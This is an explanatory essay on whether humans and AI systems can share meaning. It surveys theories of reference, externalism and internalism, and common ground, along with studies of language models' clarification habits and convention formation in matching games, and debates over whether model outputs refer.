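# Shared Meaning Between Humans and AI Systems: Reference, Translation and Understanding

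## What makes words and internal states mean something

Philosophers of language and machine-learning researchers study whether a person and a learned model (a neural network trained on data) can mean the same things by their words and internal states, and what that would require. Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing or property it is about, so "Paris" refers to Paris. Content is broader and includes whatever a word, sentence or internal state expresses or represents. Philosophers have spent more than a century on how human words come to have reference and content, and their theories are a natural place to start when asking the same question about machines.

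In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce the problem with an invented case. Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives her bank her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. The bank turns her down within minutes because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. No person took part in the decision. When Lucie asks what the number means, the bank readily answers that it represents how creditworthy she is. But the bank answers poorly when she asks what makes the number mean that, and which meaningful considerations led to it, such as her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

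It first explains how the SmartCredit network works. The network has ten layers of 128 small units, or neurons. Each neuron applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer over weighted connections, so some inputs count for more than others. There are about 150,000 connections. To train the network, the programmers took millions of old credit files, each with the score a human assessor had given at the time. They fed in a file and computed the error between the output and the assessor's score, and the program then adjusted its weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs came close to the assessors' scores. With different training data, the same program could have ended up guessing people's politics or their favourite films.

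None of this helps Lucie much. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank replies that no single number in the network means anything, and that the network as a whole yields the assessment. Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a few lines of ordinary code that test whether a number is prime. When that program prints "5009 is a prime number", anyone who reads the code can see why the output is about primes. The program has tried every whole number from 2 to 5008 as a divisor and found none that works, which is what it means for 5009 to be prime. Lucie can find nothing in SmartCredit's arithmetic that is so clearly related to creditworthiness.

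Her questions also combine three things that might have content. The first is the output, the "550" on the screen. The second is the system's internal states, such as the 13,483 or some larger pattern of activity, which might represent her income even if nobody ever looks at them. The third is the system as a speaker, something that tells Lucie her score as a loan officer would. One of these can have content when another doesn't. If a monkey at a keyboard types a line of *Hamlet* by chance, the sentence has a meaning in English, but it is odd to credit the monkey with saying anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make the same distinction for language models. They argue that a model's words may inherit reference from the texts people wrote, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

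A programmer's private intention can't be the whole account of what a program's output means, though the programmer's plans may still play some part. When SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles, prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", perhaps the programmer is speaking indirectly. Cappelen and Dever test this idea on a stop-sign detector whose only output is a blinking red light. Suppose its programmer privately decides that the light signals giraffes, but changes nothing in the code. If the programmer's intention settled what the light means, the device would now be a very bad giraffe detector, which hardly anyone will want to accept.

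### Two questions about meaning

The bank could tell Lucie what her score means and still be unable to say what makes it mean that. A semantic theory assigns contents to the expressions of a language. It says, for example, that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. A metasemantic theory explains what makes a word or state have the content it has, which is what Lucie wants to know when she asks what makes 550 an assessment of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares the two kinds of theory to two ways of studying a distant community's table manners. An anthropologist can write down the rules, or she can ask what it is about these people that puts them under those rules and not others.

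A semantic theory has to explain more than reference, because two phrases can have the same reference but differ in content. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are then true of exactly the same creatures, yet someone can be certain that every creature with a heart has a heart while having no opinion about whether it has a kidney.

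For human language, most metasemantic theories belong to one of these families:

- Some philosophers look to causal history. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because present uses of the name go back, speaker by speaker, to uses that people had for the man himself.
- Others stress deference, which is using a word to mean whatever other people, often experts, mean by it. A patient who asks whether she has lupus is asking about lupus, even if all she knows is that it is a disease.
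- Paul Grice started from speakers' intentions. A guest who says "It's late" means that she wants to go home if she intends her host to gather this, and to gather it by recognising that she intends it.
- Convention is another candidate. English speakers use "dog" for dogs because each expects the others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road, and a different sound would have served as well.
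- Teleosemantics is the family that appeals to function, biological or designed. A visual state represents a snake, and not just a thin coloured strip, because spotting snakes helped the viewer's ancestors to survive. A fuel gauge represents fuel because an engineer built it to.
- On the last approach, the right content is the one that the best interpretation would assign. Donald Davidson's principle of charity (a rule for picking the interpretation on which the speaker comes out best) favours true beliefs, and Timothy Williamson would count knowledge instead. If villagers utter a certain word whenever rain begins, "rain" is a better translation than "drought", because it makes them right most of the time.

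Philosophers can combine these families of theories. Cappelen and Dever, for example, use different families for different parts of a sentence when they extend the theories to AI systems.

### Meaning and the world outside the speaker

Several of these families share externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of a word or the surrounding community. Philosophers began to take this view seriously only in the 1970s, because of arguments that were first made about names.

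In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in 1970, Kripke argues against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the theory were right, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel". Kripke finds it obvious that they would still be referring to Gödel and would have a false belief about him. In a similar real case, many people know the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Dedekind discovered them first, but these people's word "Peano" is still not a name for Dedekind. A speaker can also refer to someone without having any belief that singles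 that person out. For example, someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still refer to him.

Kripke's alternative begins with what he calls a baptism, an event that first connects a word to a thing, either by pointing or by a description. The name then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person he heard it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Reference depends on the actual chain, even if the speaker is mistaken about it. A speaker who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if he now believes he learned the name from a man who uses it for a German spy.

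Kripke offered this account as a better picture than the one it replaced, not as a theory, and the examples seem to support that much. A causal chain may well run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not referring to the saint, so a chain is not enough for reference. The account also relies on speakers' intention to keep a word's reference, so it doesn't explain reference in terms of anything more basic.

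Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued that what is in speakers' heads does not settle what their ordinary nouns refer to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst like water and falls as rain. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. An English speaker of that time, Oscar, and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth would have had the same feelings, the same interior monologue and matching beliefs about the stuff each called "water". Still, Oscar's word would have been true of H2O and his duplicate's of XYZ.

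Putnam has to defend the claim that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750. He argues that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided the glass doesn't contain something else, such as gin. Scientists have to discover which liquids are the same, so an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken. A reader who thinks the word then covered any clear, drinkable liquid will resist this argument, and the rest of the thought experiment won't persuade them.

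For that reason Putnam's more everyday example may be the stronger one. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he used the words, "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. Putnam (1973) explains this in *Meaning and Reference* by a division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they don't need a test for gold, because they can rely on the few who have one. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas earlier philosophers had thought of every word as a tool like a hammer, which one person can use. He thought that every language has some words that work this way, though not all words do ("chair" does not). The difference between what "elm" and "beech" refer to when he uses them depends on other people, whereas on Twin Earth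 in 1750 there were no experts to defer to, and the difference in reference depended on the liquid itself.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the content of a person's thoughts, like the meaning of their words, depends partly on their community. He describes a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, but also believes that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines a situation in which the patient lives the same life, has the same physiology and hears the same words, but doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well. There the word does not mean arthritis, and the patient has had no other way to acquire the concept. Burge concludes that in this situation the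 man has no beliefs about arthritis, so his thoughts differ even though nothing inside him does.

Putnam's slogan for his own argument, that meanings "just ain't in the head", has misled people. Davidson's example of sunburn, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, shows that a state can depend on an outside cause and still be located in the person. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still on the skin. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge similarly objected that meanings are in the head and that the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

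### The internalist alternative

Internalism is the view that what goes on inside the speaker or system fixes content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes it as the view that contents depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. Philosophers call such content narrow. Internalism's appeal is easiest to see in explanations of behaviour. When Oscar and his duplicate are thirsty, both reach for the tap, and it would be strange if the two movements needed different psychological explanations. An internalist can accept Putnam's point about reference and still maintain that the two men share a narrow content, which explains their behaviour.

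Putnam had anticipated the move to a strictly internal psychology and thought it would mean a lot of work revising ordinary psychological concepts. Being jealous of someone requires that the person exist, so this psychology would have to redefine jealousy as a state one could equally have towards a hallucination. He saw no point in such revisions unless psychological laws could be stated largely in terms of internal states alone. Internalists expect that they can, but Putnam read the history of psychology as strong evidence that they can't.

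Other internalists deny that the thought experiments work. Tim Crane argues that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both communities, so he has the same concept in both, a broader one that covers the thigh. On this reading his original belief was true, which makes it strange that he gives it up when the doctor corrects him. Crane's side has to treat this as a change in how the patient will use the word from then on. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, goes further and holds that the example falls far short of showing what both camps have taken it to show. Paul Boghossian challenges externalists with Dry Earth, where our duplicates are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills the lakes and runs from the taps. Their word "water" has no liquid to refer to, and he argues that externalists have no plausible account of what these people are thinking. Externalists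 have published replies.

Robert Cummins and Noam Chomsky also object to the method itself, doubting that intuitions about imaginary planets can show what beliefs are. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, found no consensus and cited a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists. She has argued that no way of drawing the line between internal and external sorts the familiar views correctly, and that philosophers should turn to better-defined questions. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." She may be right about the direction of opinion, but the survey is better evidence of how many philosophers considered themselves externalists, at least in 2009.

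The dispute makes a practical difference to someone in Lucie's position. If externalists are right, 550 may be an assessment of her credit partly because of the assessors whose scores the programmers used for training, or because of what the bank does with the number. An internalist who thinks SmartCredit's states have contents of their own has to find the explanation in the system's 150,000 connections.

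## The difference between sharing a reference and understanding each other

Two people can use words for the same thing and still misunderstand each other, and so can a person and a machine. Even if SmartCredit's 550 does refer to Lucie's creditworthiness, it doesn't follow that she understands what the bank is telling her. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several conditions that successful communication might have to meet:

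- The two parties' words refer to the same thing.
- The parties also think of that thing in the same way, or in similar ways.
- The hearer identifies the thing for the right reason, and not by luck.
- Both parties know that the hearer has identified it.

The list runs roughly from the weakest condition to the strongest. The order isn't strict, because a hearer can have a good reason for picking out the right thing while thinking of it very differently from the speaker. Each condition also applies separately to each direction of a conversation, so a model may interpret a person's request correctly while the person misreads the model's answer.

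### Two names for one planet

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Both are Venus, but people had to discover that. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that a sentence like "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can inform someone who has used both names for years. If a name added nothing to a belief except its bearer, the two sentences would express the same belief. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer.

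Suppose a stargazer knows Venus only as Hesperus, and a friend tells her that the moon will pass in front of Phosphorus on Friday. Both names refer to the same planet, but she doesn't know that, so she has no reason to look for Hesperus on Friday.

*The Sense of Communication* (Heck, 1995) quotes Michael Dummett's objection that Frege's argument shows only that each speaker must attach some sense to a name, not that different speakers must attach the same one. The argument therefore doesn't show that people must think of a thing in the same way to understand each other.

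People may not even need to think of a thing in similar ways to communicate about it. Onofri, in *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, describes a hotel guard who sees on a security screen that someone is following a guest. The guard texts the guest, "You are in danger." The guest had glanced at the same blurred screen and decided that the man in the video was someone else. He reads the text and leaves the hotel. He has surely understood it, although the guard thinks of him as the man in the video and he does not. If that is right, a model and a person could have quite different internal representations of a thing and still understand each other when they talk about it.

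### The right man by luck

*The semantics of singular terms* (Loar, 1976) gives the best-known example of a hearer who gets the reference right and still misunderstands. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Neither realises that he is also the man being interviewed on the television in front of them. Smith says "He is a stockbroker" and means the man on television, but Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones now has a true belief about the right man. Yet if Jones asked whether Smith had worked this out from what the man reads on the train, both would agree that Jones had misunderstood.

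Loar took the case to support Frege, and thought that what Smith communicates includes a way of presenting the man. Heck's explanation starts from the purpose of understanding. People listen to each other to gain knowledge, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Suppose Tony doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair. Alex says "Eric Blair is Eric Blair", and Tony somehow comes away believing that George Orwell is Eric Blair. Tony's belief is true and concerns the right man, but she hasn't learned it from Alex.

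Using the same word for the same thing doesn't guarantee understanding either. In another of Heck's examples, Blair loses his memory and checks into a hospital, where his doctor, Tony, happens to name him "George Orwell". Alex, who knows nothing of the patient, remarks that George Orwell wrote *1984*. Tony takes this to be about her patient and believes it. Both are using the same-sounding name for the same man, but Tony is right only by accident. Requiring a single chain of uses of the kind Kripke described isn't enough, because two communities could inherit "George Orwell" from the same baptism and drift so far apart that nobody realised they were naming one man.

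Heck concludes that a hearer has to know what the name refers to. Heck also argues that two names for one person can therefore differ in meaning. This second conclusion needs the further premise that what understanding requires is part of what a name means, which a critic can reject. Byrne and Thau challenged the paper, and Heck answered them in *Communication and Knowledge*. The first conclusion matters more for whether people and models understand each other, and it doesn't depend on the premise about meaning.

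This still leaves open what counts as luck. Onofri proposes asking whether the hearer would still have the right person if his mistaken beliefs about who is who were true. Jones believes that the man on television and the man on the train are two people. If they were, he would have picked the wrong one, so he got the right man only because his belief is false. The hotel guest believes that he is not the man in the video. If he were not, Onofri says, "you" in the text message would still refer to him, because the guard sent it to his phone. This step is open to question because the guard meant to warn the man in the video, and anyone who thinks that this intention settles whom "you" refers to will say that the guest was lucky too.

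Ray Buchanan explains Loar's case differently. On his view, a speaker intends the hearer to use a particular clue. Smith's clue was that both can see a man on television, and Jones misunderstood because he used another. Andrew Peet altered the story to rule out this explanation. In his version, Jones does attend to the television, but thinks Smith is pointing out how much the man there resembles the man on the train. Jones still misunderstands Smith, even though he uses the intended clue and picks the right man.

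Unnsteinsson (2018), in *Referential Intentions*, replies that these cases all depend on Smith's false belief that there are two men. If Smith knew there was only one man, he might not care how Jones had identified him. Unnsteinsson thinks theorists should treat such confusions as special cases and not build a general theory of reference on them. That may be good advice for a theory of names, but a test of whether a model has understood someone still has to allow for luck, since people are often unsure whether two descriptions fit the same thing.

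### Common ground and how people check it

A hearer can understand a message without the speaker knowing it. Until the hotel guest replies or walks out, the guard can't tell whether the guest understood the warning, so the guard may have to run downstairs. Understanding therefore doesn't seem to require both parties to know they have succeeded, but they need to know this to rely on that understanding in what they say next.

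People in a conversation rely on what Robert Stalnaker calls common ground, which is what they take for granted and take each other to take for granted. On his account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, and if nobody objects, later remarks can presuppose it. A doctor who says "the other drug is safer" needs the patient to assume that two drugs are under discussion, and to realise that the doctor assumes this too. Buchanan describes Smith's mistake as wrongly thinking it was common ground that he and Jones were both attending to the man on television.

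The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people establish common ground, a process he called grounding. Other researchers also use that word for whatever connects language to the world. In Clark's account, one person says something and the other gives evidence of understanding it, such as saying "OK", repeating part of it, or taking a sensible next step. If the evidence is missing or looks wrong, one of them asks a question or makes a correction. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, stress two features of this account. People look for only as much evidence as their purpose requires, so air traffic controllers need more than people chatting in a checkout queue. They also try to keep their combined effort low, and one person will work harder if that reduces the total.

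Susan Brennan, one of Zeng's co-authors, had worked with Clark on how partners refer repeatedly to an object that has no ready name. The partners settle on an expression for it, an agreement that Brennan and Clark called a conceptual pact. The pact is temporary and specific to those partners. They build it from words they already share, whereas the players in David Lewis's signalling games start with signals that have no meaning.

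### How often models ask and confirm

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counts such moves in three collections of conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat contain people's exchanges with OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, people talked to another person playing an automated assistant. The researchers used a language model to label each turn after checking its labels against their own on a sample.

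Shaikh and colleagues report that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, since models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6%. But people who played the assistant also asked in only 2% of their turns, so the gap may be due more to the assistant's role than to a difference between models and humans.

The other figures are better evidence that conversations with models differ from conversations with human assistants. Users talking to models asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, while users talking to human assistants asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding or rephrased a request in about 23% of their turns with models, compared with 7% with human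 assistants. The tasks differed between the collections of conversations, so all these comparisons are rough.

Models signalled understanding more often than people did, for example by saying "I understand" or restating the request. Users often had to correct them afterwards, so Shaikh and colleagues think these phrases gave a false sense of understanding.

The team also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some can't be answered well without first asking the user a question ("I need to remove a heart"), and others need no question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered straight away, so they responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the rest. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to ask a question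 wherever a separate program predicted trouble, it scored 54%, so at least some of the failure was habit. The scores are a rough guide at best, because much stronger models have appeared since and the program that selected the requests was only modestly better than chance at predicting what users would do next.

### Settling on a short name

In a repeated reference game, a director describes pictures to a matcher, who has to pick them out. They go through the same pictures several times. Two people typically begin with a long description and end with a few words. One pair in the study by Zeng and colleagues came to call a wicker basket the "scary rodent". Such a label is useless to anyone who missed the earlier rounds, so it is good evidence that the two players have built up common ground.

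In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play 50 turns of a matching game with ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometrical shapes. The players took turns describing a figure for the other to match, and both learned after every turn whether the match was right. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56. Mixed human-AI pairs improved from 54% to only about 70%.

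People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as "the ice skater", while 95% of the descriptions in games between copies of GPT-5 were geometric or mixed geometry with analogy. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as people's own, and accuracy rose a little, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did clearly worse than pairs of people and reused fewer of each other's words. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar tendencies in interpreting descriptions. The success of two copies of GPT-5 fits this conclusion, since they presumably share all such tendencies.

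Because their players swapped roles, the overall scores combine both directions of communication. Zeng and colleagues kept the roles fixed. Their players matched 12 baskets in each of four rounds and could chat freely, so they had to find out from each other whether a description had worked. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
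|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points |

When a person described and the model matched, accuracy was the lowest of any pairing in the first round and never improved. These pairs also used the most words and turns. The model kept asking for confirmation. When one person called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", the model asked whether it had little feet, the same question it had asked in the round before. In games between two copies of the model, the matcher sometimes asked a question, got a suitable answer and still placed the wrong basket, so its questions were not reliable checks.

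When the model described baskets and a person matched them, accuracy began at 85% and then collapsed. Some matchers asked questions at first and later gave up. People's misreading of the model explains only part of the collapse, because after the first round the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. A person who understood such a description and placed the basket it described was marked wrong.

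The reverse also happened. In one game between two copies, the director described a dark oval basket when the target was a picnic basket, and the matcher placed the picnic basket. This counts as a success in the scoring, though the matcher can't have chosen correctly by understanding the description. Accuracy in these games measures whether the players ended up with the same object, which can happen by luck.

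The model's settings may also have contributed to the collapse. In follow-up games between copies of GPT-5.2, accuracy in the last round was 92% to 100% with reasoning switched on and 77% without it. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these variants only once or twice, and not with human partners.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) describes earlier tests with easier pictures, in which models were nearly as good as people at interpreting descriptions but had trouble shortening their own descriptions.

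A model can be trained to use shorter messages as a game goes on while its partner's success improves. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a model write several descriptions of the same picture for a second model to interpret. They trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that was longer or failed. In games with human matchers and sets of four photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while the matchers' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Training for success alone made the messages 7% longer, and training for brevity alone made them harder to interpret. The people in these games only listened to the model, so the results do not show whether such training would also help the model understand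 people.

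## Whether a language model's words refer to things in the world

A person and a model can end up with the same basket in a matching game even if only the person's words refer to baskets. The model's descriptions would then be useful marks that the person interprets, as a sailor interprets clouds. Some critics think this happens in every conversation with a language model.

### The argument from form

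Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this view in 2020. They defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper, pixels or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) quotes their conclusion that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

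Bender and Koller illustrated their view with a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land and learns to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. As *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, by Koch, retells the story, the octopus has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there, so Bender and Koller say that it doesn't know what "coconut" means. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became a slogan for this view.

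Applied to reference, the argument is short:

1. A language model learns only from the form of text.
2. Form does not fix reference. The letters of "Peano" could just as well have been somebody else's name.
3. So a language model's words do not refer.

Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this is different from asking whether the model's words refer to things in the world. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Similarly, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment might not know what a coconut is and still produce a word that refers to coconuts.

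### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen start with a contrast based on an example of Putnam's. At a picnic, some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Meanwhile, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The ants' trail is neither true nor false. A passer-by can read a sentence into it, but the ants haven't said anything about Peano.

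Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He had never heard of him until he read a very short article, which consisted of one false sentence crediting him with the proof. The argument then goes as follows:

- Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, because otherwise his message would not be a false statement about Peano.
- Luke has no experience of Peano and can't tell him from Gödel. So, as in Kripke's and Putnam's cases, reference doesn't require experience, the ability to recognise the thing, or true beliefs of any substance.
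- Luke differs from the ants in belonging to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
- The text that a model learns from has the same history, and this history determines what the words refer to even for a user who knows nothing about it.
- So if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

According to this reply, form alone doesn't fix reference, but a model's training text is more than form, because the people who wrote it were talking about Peano, apples and other things.

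Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion depends on language models belonging to our speech community. As evidence that they do, they point out that systems like ChatGPT talk with people in ordinary ways, but they say they have no decisive argument. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to Peano when it produces his name.

They end with another invented case, that of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he controls with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he had joined our speech community and was referring to Peano. Izzy is a good counterexample to the idea that reference requires seeing or touching things. But he is a human being who wants to get out, and Luke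 was a competent speaker of English before he read about Peano. Both lack knowledge or perception but have minds, so their cases can't show that a system without a mind would also refer.

Membership of the community might also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". This shouldn't be an obstacle for language models, since connections between words are what they handle best. A more serious candidate is intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a thick version of this requirement because, like the theory of names that Kripke opposed, it would make Luke's "Peano" refer to Gödel, who fits Luke's belief. They find a thin version more plausible, on which the speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the community has made it refer to. This intention needn't be conscious, since small children use names successfully without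 any idea of a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't say whether a model can have such an intention, but they warn against expecting more of models than of children.

### The case that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' words have no literal meaning and therefore no reference. Their first premise is that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and other attitudes. Their second is that models lack the required attitudes.

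Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, Sita's intention determines what "bat" means here, rather than the most natural interpretation in the circumstances.

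Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the glasses seem to be on Maya, until one learns that Sita has poor eyesight and can't see that far without hers. A human speaker would have meant either Sita or Maya by "she." Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model without intentions produces these sentences, nothing settles which woman "she" refers to, so the model has made no claim. The standard for words like "tall" also depends on the speaker's intentions. Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres in height, is tall for his age but short for a human being.

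Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a more general argument, since the meanings of many words shift less than these do. Sounds and marks have meanings only under some set of conventions, and the same marks could fall under many different sets. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. A speaker has to be using one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this also takes intentions and beliefs. The general argument seems weaker than the one from "bat". A single standing fact about a speaker, such as having grown up in Leeds, could settle the meanings of thousands of words at once, and it isn't obvious that only an intention could do this.

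For the second premise they don't require conscious intentions. On their account Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of that animal leads her to say "bat". They give several reasons why nothing like this happens in a model:

- Before the model processes a text, a program breaks it into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often not words or meaningful parts of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this discards the information about which units have meaning.
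- The token for "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that encodes it) whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Engineers can train the same kind of network on images, brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they encode language.
- The network learns to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the processing. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that older systems gave an ambiguous word like "bank" one fixed vector. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, starts from such a vector and replaces it, layer by layer, with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This matters because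 Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions requires an internal state that differs between the two senses and leads to the word. They can still reply that even these later vectors can be interpreted in many ways, so it remains to be shown that one of them represents the animal.

In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea raises another doubt about arguing from the details of a model's machinery. A description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them.

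Anyone who holds that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. The user takes "bat" to stand for the animal because this makes the answer relevant and probably true. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's terms, the user has given the output an ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. The pretence is worthwhile because it often leads to true beliefs. But if outputs are meaningless, a user who took the answer to be about cricket bats would not have misunderstood it, and a model that gave the wrong date for a battle would not have said anything false. Many people will think these consequences are a good reason to look for a mistake in the premises.

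### What could do the work of intentions

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and tries to show that their words refer anyway. His argument is mainly about names, but he extends it to what he calls paradigm terms, a class of general terms that includes words for kinds. He also argues that when a model's words refer, they refer to the same things ours do.

Kripke's reason for requiring an intention was to exclude new practices, such as calling an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch builds on this in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, arguing that what matters is that new uses of a name continue the old ones. People are free to use a name differently, so for them this continuity depends on an intention. They need the intention only when they first learn the name, and afterwards it is enough that no conflicting intention interferes. A model lacks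 this freedom because its builders made it to continue using words as its training text does, and Koch thinks this design secures the continuity.

Two critics say that Koch has misdescribed how models learn. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, observes that models build vectors from word statistics, which is probably not how people learn to talk. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, compares a model's use of online posts to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, regardless of what the books say. Koch has replied to Green that his claim is about what the builders made the model do, not how the model does it. The same reply seems to work against Wheeler. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence.

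Names that many people share are a harder problem for Koch. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem against Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name in a system's output refers to the main causal source of the system's information. On that proposal, if a famous boxer is the main source for "Muhammad", a system that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. On Koch's account, a model has learned from text that continues many different practices of using "Muhammad", and designing it to continue old uses doesn't determine which of those practices it continues.

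An example of Wheeler's suggests part of an answer. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages there addressed to "SAMUEL". The form each man filled in when he became a customer determines which Samuel a message is about, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man when it is sent. The surrounding conversation might similarly determine what a chatbot's words refer to. The comparison isn't perfect, because people built the bank's system to keep track of its customers.

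Green also proposes a simpler way for models to use words with their ordinary meanings. If someone repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, but is sensitive to which word is the noun as they do so, then "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so their words should refer too. Koch replies that the speaker must also intend to utter a sentence of that language, since a competent speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" hasn't used the word. This is a weak counterexample, because coughing involves no sensitivity to grammar and so fails Green's condition too.

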